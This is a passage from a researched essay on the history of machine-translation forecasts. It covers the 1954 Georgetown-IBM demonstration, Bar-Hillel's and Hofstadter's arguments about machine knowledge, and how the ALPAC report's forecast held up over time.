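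Where a Russian word really was ambiguous, the codes worked only for the chosen sentences. *Yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears", "constitutes" and several other things. The program chose between the first two by checking a signal on the item just before the verb. Garvin had given *Vladimir* the signal for "appears", so the program always chose that meaning after the name, which was correct in "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". The Russian for *compounds* carried the signal for "constitutes", which gave "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry". The subject of that sentence is *science*, and the program got the verb right because *compounds* happened to stand next to it.

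### Dostert's forecast and its retellings

Dostert told the audience that "interlingual meaning conversion by electronic process in important functional areas of several languages" might well be "an accomplished fact" in "five, perhaps three years". He seems to have meant technical fields by "functional areas", and he expected each field to have its own dictionary at first, with everyday language to follow later. He also emphasised that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. IBM printed the forecast and this caveat in a single sentence of its press release, along with Dostert's description of the demonstration as "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the Wright brothers made their first flights.

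Dostert's range runs from 1957 to 1959, and 1959 is the year to test because it is closer to when the event happened. "Meaning conversion" sets no standard of quality, so it is less clear what had to happen by then. On the loosest reading, Dostert was predicting the gist milestone for technical texts. By the mid-1960s, scientists were using raw output to find out what Russian papers were about, so the forecast was about five years too early, but they could do this from only one language. If the forecast required "several languages", as it said, it came true in the late 1990s, almost forty years late. If Dostert meant output good enough to save a professional time, machines reached that level for technical texts around 2010, about fifty years late.

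The strictest of these readings is probably closest to what Dostert meant. In a 1955 article that Hutchins quotes, Dostert wrote that the experiment had produced "authentic, and clear translation" and had not confirmed any need for human editing before or after translation. The forecast was still wrong if we allow for a delay in funding. Georgetown received its first large grant in June 1956, so the five years would have ended in 1961.

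Newspapers soon dropped the qualifications. The day after the demonstration, Ubell reported that the scientists hoped such machines would be "freely translating all languages" within a few years. Five weeks later, in the Globe and Mail's *Electronic Translations Possible in Five Years* (1954), Sheridan predicted that if scientists started at once, they would have a machine in three to five years that could translate a whole Russian book at a glance. Dostert had used the same image to explain what machines could not yet do. By 1 March, the Financial Times' *The Electronic Translator* (1954) was reporting hopes that a multilingual translator for businessmen and scientists "will really have arrived" by 1958. Modern encyclopaedias often shorten the story further, to a claim that machine translation would be solved within three to five years.

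The caveat was easy to find. The Jamestown Post-Journal, a local paper in New York State, ran it eight days after the demonstration, in *Electronic Brain Translates From Russian to English* (1954), and the Journal of the Franklin Institute reprinted it in March as *Electronic Translation* (1954). Ornstein warned readers of Science in 1955 that the publicity had made the problem look largely solved, and that a machine able to turn a Russian scientific book into acceptable English was still a long way off. So the forecast people remember is bolder than the one Dostert made, though his was still too optimistic on every reading.

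The people building the systems gave the same estimate, three to five years, for very different problems. Dostert told Ubell that translation was three to five years away, and that machines able to read printed Russian possibly were too. Cuthbert Hurd, who directed IBM's part of the project, said that IBM would design a special translating computer, ready in three to five years, by which time Georgetown expected to finish the linguistic work. *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins 1994) reprints the New York Times report of Hurd's statement. Careful estimates for print recognition, computer design and Russian grammar would be unlikely to match, so "three to five years" was probably a way of saying "soon". An expert panel in 1971 gave estimates of five to ten years, only a little longer.

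### A hundred rules and an "overdesigned" computer

Dostert also made a numerical projection, which is easier to check. IBM reported his estimate that translating scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as 100 rules. According to Ubell, he said 100 rules would govern 20,000 words. In February, Sheridan told the Globe and Mail that 60 to 100 rules would be enough for a dictionary of 60,000 entries.

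The demonstration program had one rule for about every 42 dictionary items. Dostert projected one for every 200 words, and Sheridan one for every 600 to 1,000. Both men therefore assumed that most of the grammar was already in place and further work would mainly add vocabulary. IBM made the same assumption in its press release, which said the original six rules would "remain basic" however many were added.

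Georgetown's own research soon showed otherwise. *Brief History Of Machine Translation Research* (Dostert, 1957), a progress report written three years after the demonstration, reports that analyzing Russian noun and verb endings alone took some 500 programming statements. A statement is a smaller unit than a rule, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but endings are only a small part of what a translation program has to handle. The rules for deciding whether an English noun needs "the" were right about 80% of the time on the texts tested. English uses articles so often that a program that gets one in five wrong makes mistakes in almost every paragraph. Three years was the early end of Dostert's own forecast, and he wrote in the report that the field was "still barely past the threshold" of its investigation.

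Dostert called the 701 "overdesigned" for translation because engineers had given it many functions for astronomy and physics, and he looked forward to simpler and cheaper machines. By that reasoning, computers were already powerful enough, and when machine translation would arrive depended on the linguists. The 701 performed about 60,000 operations per sentence, according to Ubell, which was well within its abilities.

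According to Ornstein, the 250 dictionary items took up 6,000 of the machine's storage locations, or 24 each. At that rate, the 20,000 words Dostert projected would have needed 480,000 locations, almost sixty times the 8,192 on the magnetic drums that held the dictionary. Hurd told the New York Times that the 701 could store a million five-letter words. He may have been counting magnetic tape, which takes much longer to search. Sheridan, who had written the program, thought it could handle about 500 words and that further work would need a different machine.

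"Overdesigned" was thus a fair description of the 701's arithmetic for this one method, which used a tiny dictionary and a brief check of neighbouring words. But it was a poor guide to what good translation would take, since the neural systems that eventually matched professionals do vastly more arithmetic per sentence than the 701 did. The builders had mistaken the needs of their own program for the needs of the task. Anyone who estimates an anchor from an early system risks making the same mistake.

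### Why the demonstration misled people

The 701 printed clear and mostly idiomatic sentences. In *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954*, Garvin (1967), the linguist who wrote the rules, explains why a bigger dictionary would not have produced more of them, although an observer could reasonably have expected it to. The rules could use only the item immediately to the left or right, choose between two equivalents at most, and swap only neighbours. When a correct choice needed a rule the program lacked, Garvin "arbitrarily" put a translation that suited the test sentences into the dictionary. He gave each Russian case ending a single English preposition, the one that seemed most frequent.

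Longer dictionaries make all these limits worse. A word with two meanings in 61 chosen sentences may have ten in a chemistry journal, and the word that determines which one is meant may be at the other end of the sentence. The test sentences also lacked much of ordinary Russian, including negation, questions and subordinate clauses.

The demonstration was at least partly genuine, though some rival researchers came close to calling it a fraud. They complained that the program might as well have retrieved whole English sentences from memory. Hutchins thinks this was true of the general sentences, but only partly true of the chemistry ones. With more vocabulary, the program could have translated any number of sentences saying that people prepare one substance from another. Garvin maintained that the program's six rules dealt with genuine translation decisions, and he expected to add the missing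 rules later without discarding those six.

That expectation was wrong too. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reports that the Georgetown researchers studied the 1954 codes for a few months after their grant arrived and decided not to continue with them. According to Dostert, the change was slower, and several members of the project were still extending the 1954 technique and preparing a second experiment in 1957. By then they were competing with colleagues who analysed the grammar of whole sentences, which the 1954 program had never attempted. Georgetown eventually chose one of these other methods, which its developers called general analysis, and built its later systems on it without the six rules that were to "remain basic".

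The polished sentences of 1954 later did the field some harm, because the funding review of 1966 compared them with the output of real Georgetown systems, which looked worse. Another misleading demonstration took place in 1961, when Ariadne Lukjanow, who had left Georgetown to found a company, presented a system at a conference in Teddington, England. It produced excellent translations from the newspaper Pravda, but the demonstrators refused to try any other Russian text. Hutchins concludes that they had clearly deceived the audience.

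### Promises and money

Dostert wanted the demonstration to attract research funds, and indirectly it did. Soviet scientists read about the experiment, and one of them, Dimitrij Panov, visited IBM in New York in early 1954 and apparently saw the program run. Panov's survey of the subject that autumn won support from the KGB, and by 1956 his institute could demonstrate its own English-to-Russian program, with a vocabulary of about a thousand words in each language. Dostert acknowledged that the announcement of the Soviet program was "not unrelated" to the renewal of American support. Georgetown's grant came a few months later, officially from the National Science Foundation but in fact from the Central Intelligence Agency. Hutchins puts it at about $400,000 over the first three years and nearly $1.5 million after that.

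The forecast was wrong, but it helped secure funding. Dostert may have sincerely believed it, since he had started as a sceptic and changed his mind before there was any grant to win. But a builder who needs a sponsor has good reason to name a date the sponsor is willing to wait for. A forecast of twenty years would have been more accurate on some readings, but it would probably have interested nobody at the CIA. Sponsors also had little means of checking forecasts, and Hutchins thinks that the Defense Department, the armed services and the CIA all accepted optimistic ones far too uncritically.

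### Programmes with targets

Later programmes were much larger. Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992, cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The Ministry of International Trade and Industry paid for it. Its planners hoped for advances in translation, among other applications, but the engineers built a family of computers that carried out many steps of logical inference in parallel. When the project ended, JIPDEC (1993), a Japanese computing organisation, set aside two years to spread its "parallel knowledge processing technology". Building these computers was an achievement, but it can't show whether a forecast about translation was right. The project illustrates Muehlhauser's distinction between forecasting a capability and forecasting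 the technical means of reaching it.

The European Community's Eurotra project, in the 1980s and early 1990s, set out to design one translation system for all the Community's official languages, but ended without one that the Community's translators could use. In the late 2000s, the GALE programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had yearly accuracy targets for translation from Arabic and Chinese into English. Editors corrected the output until it had the right meaning, and the number of corrections determined the score.

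Judging any of these programmes fairly would require comparing the wording of each original target with the result for the same year. General reputation is not enough evidence, so none of the three counts as a hit or a miss here. Whether targets tied to a score came true more often than open-ended promises is therefore still unsettled.

There is better evidence that errors show sooner in forecasts that give numbers. Within three years, work by Dostert's own team had cast clear doubt on his estimate of 100 rules. His promise about "important functional areas" can still be judged wrong by anywhere from five to fifty years, depending on how a reader interprets it. If a sponsor in 1954 had asked for 20,000 words and an agreed error rate on texts that Georgetown hadn't seen, the first year's test would have exposed the problem.

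Even a good record for yearly targets would need careful interpretation. Builders already know roughly what their system can do, so they can judge a target one year ahead much more easily than a date five years off. Targets are also partly instructions, so an agency may choose one it expects teams to miss, to push them, or one it expects them to reach, to defend its budget. Once money depends on a score, developers have reason to raise it any way they can, including by training a system on the metric itself, though GALE's use of human editors made that harder.

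## Arguments from what translation requires

While Dostert and Sheridan were predicting when machine translation would arrive, other people were asking what a translator has to know and whether a machine could ever have that knowledge. This approach is task decomposition applied to the hardest part of translation. An expert panel in 1971 divided translation into five levels of information, but the earlier arguments mostly concerned the difficulty of deciding what an ambiguous word or phrase means.

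### Weaver and the words on either side

In *Translation*, the memorandum that launched the field, Weaver (1949) was optimistic that context could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word. He asked readers to imagine a page under an opaque mask with a hole one word wide. Someone who sees only the word "fast" can't tell whether it means "rapid" or "motionless". If the hole is widened to show N words on either side, the meaning becomes clear once N is large enough. Weaver thought this had to be true in principle, because anyone who has read the whole of a well-written book knows what the word in the middle of it means.

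The practical question was how small N could be. Weaver guessed that it might be zero for an article on a known mathematical subject and very low for chemistry or engineering, but he doubted that five words on each side would settle 98% of cases in sociology. Bar-Hillel (1951) reported an encouraging early result in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*. Abraham Kaplan, working for the RAND Corporation, had found that two words on each side removed nearly all the ambiguity that the rest of the sentence could remove.

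Weaver knew that a program could not look up every phrase. In a letter to Wiener he had imagined a vocabulary of 2,000 words, which gives four million two-word combinations, and he thought a computer could handle that many. But the same vocabulary gives 32 million billion five-word sequences, the length needed to include two words of context on each side of a word. Weaver called such numbers "horrifying" and hoped that statistical studies of language would lead to a way of using the context that took less computation.

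He gave no date. He thought that machines could almost surely translate with a known percentage of error, but that "perfect" translation was almost surely out of reach. He was pessimistic about translating literature.

### The box in the pen

In his survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), Bar-Hillel wrote that he was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation in June 1952. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had 200 to 250 full-time workers worldwide and spent three million dollars a year. He visited almost all the main American groups in autumn 1958 and found that many still thought fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) a reasonable goal. He replied to them in an appendix to the survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*.

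In his example, a boy called Little John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that *pen* has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Every reader with good English picks the enclosure at once.
2. Readers can do this because they know the relative sizes of things. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen.
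3. No program has this knowledge, and showing it more of the text does not help. Weaver's point about the whole book is true only of intelligent readers, who bring the knowledge with them.
4. Nobody can supply the knowledge. The machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, an idea Bar-Hillel called "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts because they infer them. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven. There was no serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.
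5. Sentences like this turn up at least occasionally. A translation service that promises the quality of a qualified human translator therefore has to employ a human editor.

Bar-Hillel also explained why progress looked faster than it was. If each word in a twenty-word Russian sentence has two English renderings on average, the sentence has a few tens of thousands of candidate translations. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four cuts this to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, so the work looks nearly done. But picking one candidate out of 81 still takes more than six yes-or-no choices, compared with about 15 for picking one out of 30,000. Bar-Hillel thought that even this reduction was beyond the methods of the day, which left at least five or six words unsettled in an average sentence from a scientific article.

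Bar-Hillel saw this as a case of the "80% fallacy", a term he took from the linguist William Bull and two co-authors. The fallacy is to assume that the last 20% of a job will take a quarter of the effort spent on the first 80%. He expected it to take many times that effort, and thought a few per cent could never be done.

### From "foreseeable future" to "never"

Bar-Hillel had started with a milder claim. In 1951 he wrote that accurate, fully automatic translation was "not achievable in the foreseeable future". He thought that to resolve ambiguity, a machine would need either data on how often words follow one another in the foreign language or a "learning" organ, which engineers had barely begun to build. Opening the first conference on machine translation in June 1952, he described a single, fully automatic translation of each sentence as "practically excluded", even for scientific texts,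 but he would not call it impossible in principle.

Two years later, in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, Bar-Hillel (1954) argued that a machine less complex than a human being would produce a worthless translation of a novel, and that one as complex would probably take "millennia" to build. He was much more hopeful about scientific papers, where he thought it obvious that machines could do something useful.

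By 1960 Bar-Hillel believed he could almost prove that FAHQT was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". In the appendix meant to supply this proof, however, he concluded only that FAHQT was out of the question "for the foreseeable future". By April 1962 he had dropped this caution. He wrote in *The Future of Machine Translation* that the quality of unaided machine output, even for scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators", and he called complete automation "wholly utopian".

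His example this time was the phrase "slow neutrons and protons". A physicist usually knows whether the protons are slow too, but a program can only apply an arbitrary rule. His reasoning was the same as in 1960. In 1951 he had counted a learning machine as one of two ways around the obstacle, but in 1962 he put such machines among the "countless speculations" of the field's lunatic fringe and said that proposals to translate with them were premature at best.

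Others who knew the programs well shared Bar-Hillel's pessimism. Anthony Oettinger's group at Harvard had written a program that found every grammatical structure a sentence could have, and it found far more than anyone expected. In *The State of the Art of Automatic Language Translation*, Oettinger (1963) cited a rule against "people who apply for marriage licenses wearing shorts", which can be read as referring to shorts that are wearing marriage licences. He agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique and called the outlook for FAHQT "grim". But he rejected Bar-Hillel's claim that grammars like Harvard's would need an unmanageable number of rules. Harvard had just cut its grammar from 3,500 rules to 2,100 while making it somewhat more powerful.

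### Which premises failed

Bar-Hillel was right about the programs of 1960. They had no information about the sizes of boxes and pens, and a longer stretch of text would not have given them any. He was also right that nobody was going to write all such facts down.

Bar-Hillel's fourth step fails because it assumes that somebody would have to give the machine these facts. A neural translation system learns from the work of human translators, who knew which things fit inside others, so nobody has to tell it how big a playpen is. After enough sentences about children, toys and furniture, a network translating into German can give *Laufstall* (playpen) a higher probability than *Stift* (writing pen) in a passage like the one about Little John. The infinite number of facts doesn't matter either, because the network computes a probability for each new sentence instead of looking up a stored answer.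 Bar-Hillel himself had pointed out that people don't store all their facts.

The fifth step has a different flaw, which was there from the start. Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like his occur. His standard was the average human translator, who sometimes makes mistakes, and he said he was "comparing averages only". By that standard, a program can fail on every sentence like his and still equal the human if it makes fewer mistakes elsewhere. The professional translations that Läubli and colleagues checked contained enough mistakes to make this possible.

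#### How later systems handle such sentences

Learning from translated text did not remove the difficulty at once. *The Box is in the Pen* (Jie He and colleagues, 2020) tested neural systems on 1,200 items written to require common sense, each with a right and a wrong translation. The systems chose the right one 60.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and scored only 31% on a stricter measure that also required consistency. *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) found that systems improved at this kind of reasoning when developers added knowledge from pretraining, in which a network first learns from large amounts of ordinary text. This is roughly what one would expect if the missing facts appear in the world's text but too rarely in the part that people have translated.

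Farrell, who writes on translation technology, had three programs translate the original example into Italian. OpenAI's GPT-4 translated *pen* as *penna*, the writing tool, while Google Translate and DeepL used *recinto*, an enclosure such as a sheep pen. Farrell doesn't accept that the last two programs have refuted Bar-Hillel or learned anything about size, and notes that the wording is ambiguous even for people, since John might live on a farm. But Bar-Hillel allowed only two meanings, and *recinto* is the correct one. Even so, one sentence is weak evidence, especially when researchers have quoted it for more than sixty years and it may well be in the training data.

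A better source is *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (Davis, 2023), a list of sentences that look easy but that the leading programs have mistranslated. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, began the list in 2016 and retested the sentences every few months. One is "The mechanic we called to fix the clocks has stopped working." French has one verb for a person who works and another for a clock that works. In March 2023 Google Translate, DeepL and Bing Chat, which presumably ran on GPT-4, used the correct verb, but ChatGPT did not. When Davis changed the sentence to involve several mechanics, a clock and a dishwasher, only Bing Chat translated it correctly.

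Another item closely resembles Bar-Hillel's. Henry sits down between Marie and the stage, so that *sa vue* is blocked. The French phrase can mean "his view" or "her view". A reader who pictures the seats knows that the blocked view is Marie's, but all five programs that Davis tested wrote "his view".

Davis warns that the list is not a benchmark, because he picked the sentences for being troublesome. But it shows that mistakes of Bar-Hillel's type persisted in the best programs of early 2023, even as the programs steadily improved. By 2025 the best programs matched commissioned translators in many language pairs, so any such mistakes that remained harmed the programs' translations there no more than the translators' own mistakes harmed theirs.

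### Whether Weaver was right after all

Weaver was right that a program could use the surrounding words to choose a word's meaning, but he overestimated what those words could do alone. A program given only the passage about Little John can't work out what *pen* means, however many of the surrounding words it uses. Modern systems also use what they have learned from an enormous number of other texts. Bar-Hillel objected that context helps only a reader who already has the relevant knowledge. That is still true, but a program can now get that knowledge from text.

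It does so statistically, as Weaver had hoped. It estimates probabilities for word sequences absent from its training data, which avoids his "horrifying" list of phrases. Bar-Hillel, by contrast, argued against the "overestimation of statistics" in a section of his 1960 survey, and wanted no machine to choose a translation by frequency alone. He reasoned that output with 5% of its sentences wrong might read so smoothly that nobody would notice the errors. The "Python Cultural Festival" in Microsoft's 2018 output showed that his warning still applied.

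Weaver's favourite idea was to translate through a base common to all languages, which he compared to a basement shared by tall towers. He thought the most promising way to translate from Chinese to Arabic was to go down from one language to this base and then up to the other. He expected this to require a tremendous amount of work on the logical structure of languages. Researchers eventually built successful systems without doing that work first, so Weaver gets credit for one of his other suggestions.

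### Hofstadter's case against Google Translate

Douglas Hofstadter made the argument again in January 2018, when neural systems were already in public use. He was a cognitive scientist best known for the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and had also translated Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into English verse. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, he tried the program on French, German and Chinese.

Hofstadter began with a couple who own two of everything, "his car and her car". In French, the word for "his" or "her" agrees in gender with the thing owned, so Google's translation, *sa voiture et sa voiture*, loses the distinction between his and hers. He then wrote a French version that made the owners' sexes explicit and had Google translate it into English. The table shows the result, along with three examples from books he was reading.

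| Original | Google Translate, 2018 | Hofstadter's reading |
|---|---|---|
| French: *sa voiture à elle et sa voiture à lui* | "his own car and his own car" | Her car and his car |
| German: *Wissenschaftlerinnen kamen sowieso nicht in frage* | "scientists did not question anyway" | Female scholars had no place in the system |
| Chinese: a man still supervises graduate students | "He is still a graduate student" | He was still supervising his graduate students |
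| Chinese: 南书房行走 | "South study walking" | "South Study special aide", an assistant to the emperor |

The last phrase had baffled Hofstadter too. He looked it up on the web and worked through several Chinese pages before he understood it.

He concluded from these failures that the program related words only to other words, not to ideas, and that good translation needs ideas. A friend suggested that a database a million or a billion times larger might solve the problem. Hofstadter disagreed, because he thought more data would bring a machine no closer to understanding. Unlike Bar-Hillel in 1962, he saw no reason in principle why machines could not one day translate admirably. But they would first have to be as full of "ideas, emotions, and experiences" as people are, and he believed that was "extremely far away", or at least fervently hoped so.

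Critics mostly accepted Hofstadter's examples. The blog post *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) agreed that Google Translate did not usually match even good human translators, though it said Hofstadter was badly wrong elsewhere. In Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018), a contributor translated the Chinese memoir before looking at Hofstadter's version, and described Hofstadter's complaint as being that the program was not as good as he was. That is a fair objection to his standard, because he spent hours on one paragraph and had native speakers check his work, which few commissioned translators can do.

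The weakness he found with *his* and *hers* lasted for years. In March 2023, Davis asked six programs to translate "They gave birth" into French, and five of them used the masculine *ils*. But his larger claim was in doubt within six or seven years, once language models were matching commissioned professionals. These models were designed and trained differently, so they don't strictly test what a billion times more data would have done for the Google Translate of 2018, but they count against the idea that translating well requires human emotions and experiences. Either the models have something equivalent, or ordinary professional translation doesn't require it.

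Hofstadter's own standard was higher. He wanted machines to handle jokes, poems and novels, and said he would bow out when a program wrote an artistic novel in rhyming English verse. Tests on news and amateur fiction cannot show whether a machine meets that standard.

#### Hofstadter's change of view

By 2022, Hofstadter granted that Google Translate and DeepL had improved, and he was testing them with nonsense, as Mind Matters reported in *What Happens When You Feed a Translation Program Utter Nonsense?* (2022). In an interview with the podcast host Amy Jo Kim, *Doug Hofstadter* (2023), he listed translation among the "unreachable goals" that machines had begun to reach. He had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind, but he was now torn between thinking they would eclipse people in five years and thinking it would take twenty.

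Hofstadter's test for meaning seems to have stayed the same. He told Kim that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world coherently over a long time, an idea he had discussed at length in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In 2018 he saw no sign of this in Google Translate, but by 2023 he felt he had to credit chatbots with meaning, and therefore with ideas. He was also astonished that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. His view of what understanding requires had led him to rule out this kind of machine, which later changed his mind.

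Hofstadter's change of mind may have been less sudden than it looked. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), a forum post with excerpts from the interview, notes that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. If so, his judgment of "extremely far away" may have been based more on hope than on his analysis of translation.

### An obstacle without a date

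Bar-Hillel and Hofstadter were both right that translators use knowledge that is not on the page, and the programs each man examined did badly because they lacked it. For anyone deciding what to fund in 1960, Bar-Hillel's argument was a much better guide than Dostert's forecast of three to five years. Bar-Hillel's 1951 forecast, "not in the foreseeable future," remained correct for more than sixty years.

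The stronger versions are false, because unaided machine output has matched ordinary professional quality in many language pairs. The WMT tests left out scientific papers, which Bar-Hillel wrote about, but the results still count against his claim because he considered science easier than other writing. His 1954 remark about novels is also false as worded, since judges gave machine translations of an amateur story some of their highest scores, which they would be unlikely to give worthless work.

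Bar-Hillel and Hofstadter both went wrong in moving from "no known method can do this" to a claim about time. An analysis of the task can support the first statement, but it can't show how quickly people will find new methods. The same argument held for six decades after Bar-Hillel made it and for about seven years after Hofstadter did, and a reader could not have told from the argument which to expect.

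Bar-Hillel also wrote in 1962 that even if the next generation of computers translated a page in ten seconds instead of a minute, it would make little difference unless the quality improved. He was right about programs with fixed rules, which produce the same translation at any speed, but not about programs that learn, because a faster computer lets them learn from more text.

His most useful forecast was therefore the one from 1951, in which he specified that machines would need either statistics on word sequences or the ability to learn. A reader who watched for those two developments would have noticed IBM's statistical system at the end of the 1980s and the neural systems of the 2010s, but would still have needed other evidence to estimate how long each would take to reach professional quality.

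## The ALPAC report as a forecast

Bar-Hillel and Oettinger argued mainly from examples. The agencies funding the research asked for a broader investigation. In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation, acting also for the Department of Defense and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on machine translation. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, first met in April 1964. The Academy published the committee's report, *Language and Machines*, in November 1966.

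The members who served until the end were Pierce, the psychologist John B. Carroll, the linguist Eric Hamp, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, Oettinger, and David Hays of the RAND Corporation. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, notes that Hays and Oettinger had both worked on machine translation and had lost faith in it. The panel therefore probably leaned towards pessimism, whereas experts tend to be optimistic about their own field. However, it also heard from people who were still building systems, including Garvin, who had written the rules for the 1954 demonstration.

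The committee decided that the agencies could justify funding research if it was intellectually valuable and relevant to their work, or development if it clearly promised early savings or better performance. It found that most of the money for machine translation had been given for practical reasons, so it studied Russian translation for the US government as a whole. Only six of the report's 34 main pages deal with the state of machine translation.

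The ALPAC report contains measurements of machine output in the mid-1960s, a forecast, and advice on what to fund. Each should be judged separately, because the forecast could be right even if the advice was poor.

### What the committee measured

The committee took its reading-test results from a study that Orr and Small (1967) later published in full as *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents*. Technically trained readers took comprehension tests on Russian papers in one of three versions: raw output from the Air Force's system, the same output corrected by an editor, or an ordinary human translation. The table compares the first two groups with readers of the human translation, using the preliminary figures available to the committee.

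| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Readers of unedited machine translations understood more than two-thirds as much as readers of a human translation, so the machine translations conveyed what the papers were about. In the earth sciences, editing them hardly improved comprehension.

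Carroll ran a separate experiment on translation quality, reported in Appendix 10. He took 144 sentences from a Russian book on cybernetics, each in three human and three machine translations. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and 18 people who read scientific Russian well rated the translations for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. Nobody saw more than one translation of the same sentence. To measure fidelity, Carroll asked raters how much they learned from the original, or from a careful English version of it, that they had not already learned from the translation.

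The undergraduates gave the human translations average scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for intelligibility, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that "the general idea is intelligible only after considerable study". The translation that scored 8.21 was dictated quickly. Some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones, but every machine translation was significantly worse on average than every human one. The translations ranked in almost the same order for fidelity.

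The post-editing comparison in Appendix 14 had a less clear result. Twenty-three people, mostly working translators, translated one excerpt from the same book and corrected machine output for another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks, and 12 of the 23 were faster at correcting. The four fastest translators slowed from 16.3 words a minute to 10.4 when they edited, while the four slowest sped up from 5.3 to 8.5. Eight people found editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, and most of the rest saw no difference. Machine output may already have saved slower translators time in 1965, although the sample was small and each person did the two tasks on different passages.

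#### Costs and readers

The Air Force paid about $40 per 1,000 Russian words for translation by its own staff, $36 for edited machine output and $33 for contract translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that employed part-time specialists, charged $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words ($16 per 1,000 English words) and guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days on average, mostly because of editing and production. The committee could not understand why the Air Force did not use the Joint Publications Research Service instead.

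Raw output cost only $7.63, but it took longer to read. The committee therefore calculated the saving per 1,000 words as:

saving = human cost − machine cost − (readers × hourly pay × extra reading time)

If readers are paid $10 an hour and each needs an extra 0.08 hours to read raw output, the saving in dollars is 21.60 − 7.63 − 0.80 × the number of readers. It becomes a loss at 18 readers. One agency printed 175 copies of most translations, so the committee concluded that raw output usually cost more than it saved.

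This result depends on two doubtful assumptions. The committee counted each printed copy as a reader, even though it worried elsewhere about translations that nobody read. It also assumed that raw output took twice as long to read as a human translation, a figure from Carroll's experiment, in which people timed themselves both reading and rating isolated sentences. Orr and Small's readers were only 21% slower with raw output. Using that figure would move the break-even point to between 65 and 85 readers, although neither calculation includes the cost of misunderstanding.

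### The forecast and its basis

The committee defined machine translation as producing "useful target text" from machine-readable text without any human translation or editing. It wrote that, by this definition, there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect". It later repeated that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It admitted that a sudden success was possible, but thought one very unlikely.

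The panel did not calculate this forecast, so it counts as expert intuition, though the panel had looked at far more evidence than most. When Georgetown tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, it needed editors, as did the Air Force. Garvin and J. C. R. Licklider of IBM both said they would not advise their companies to offer a translation service. The final figures had little influence on the wording, since *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing* (Pierce, 1965), a draft with blanks where the sample translations were to go, made the forecast in nearly the same words.

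Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT, told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day. But he said it required basic knowledge that researchers lacked, and that it was "anybody's guess" when they would have it. He expected rapid advances in computers to make such translation economical if it proved possible, but he did not expect them to supply the missing knowledge.

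### The forecast after five, ten and thirty years

The forecast's score depends on how many years count as "immediate" and how good a translation must be to count as "useful", because neither word has a clear cutoff.

After five years the forecast looked sound. Sinaiko (1971), in *Translation by Computer*, compared the Air Force's 1964 output for a Russian paper with its 1971 output for the same paper, produced by a newer system. The share of untranslated words rose from 1.2% to 2.3%, while the share printed with several alternative meanings fell from 6.3% to 5.3%. Editors changed about 35% of the English words in the 1971 version and worked at 400 words an hour, slower than the 450 for people translating unaided. The comparison covered a single paper and used crude measures, but it gave no sign of a breakthrough. The committee's forecast was clearly better than that of Ross Macdonald, director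 of the Georgetown project, who had responded to the committee by predicting freely usable machine translation within four to five years.

The ten-year score depends on what counts as useful. Scientists at Oak Ridge had been ordering unedited translations from a Georgetown system since 1964. *Computerized Russian Translation at ORNL* (Jordan, Brown and Hutton, 1977) cites a survey of 58 users there and in Europe, of whom 92.4% called the quality good or acceptable. 96% had recommended the service to colleagues or would do so, and 87% preferred it to a human translation that took three times as long. These people had chosen to use the system, so they were easier to satisfy than most readers, but they were getting useful text without an editor. For such readers, the committee was wrong about the present as well as the future, since the service had begun two years before the report came out.

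The committee also described a higher goal of producing English that was accurate, readable and eventually indistinguishable from what an American scientist would write. By that standard, the forecast was still right in 1976. Jordan and colleagues themselves reported that Oak Ridge's linguistic method was essentially unchanged from Georgetown's and that its dictionary was largely the same.

In 1996 the forecast was still right by the higher standard. The Defense Department's research agency was again paying for machine translation and, as White (1993) describes, testing it for adequacy, fluency and how well readers understood it. Church and a co-author (1991) saw commercial uses beginning to appear. But programs did not match professional translators on whole documents until 2024 or 2025 at the earliest. The committee deserves little credit for the later part of that wait, because "immediate"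 does not mean within thirty years. The committee also did not predict that machine translation would never work, though Hutchins reports that the public and many scientists concluded it was hopeless.

### Objections to the report

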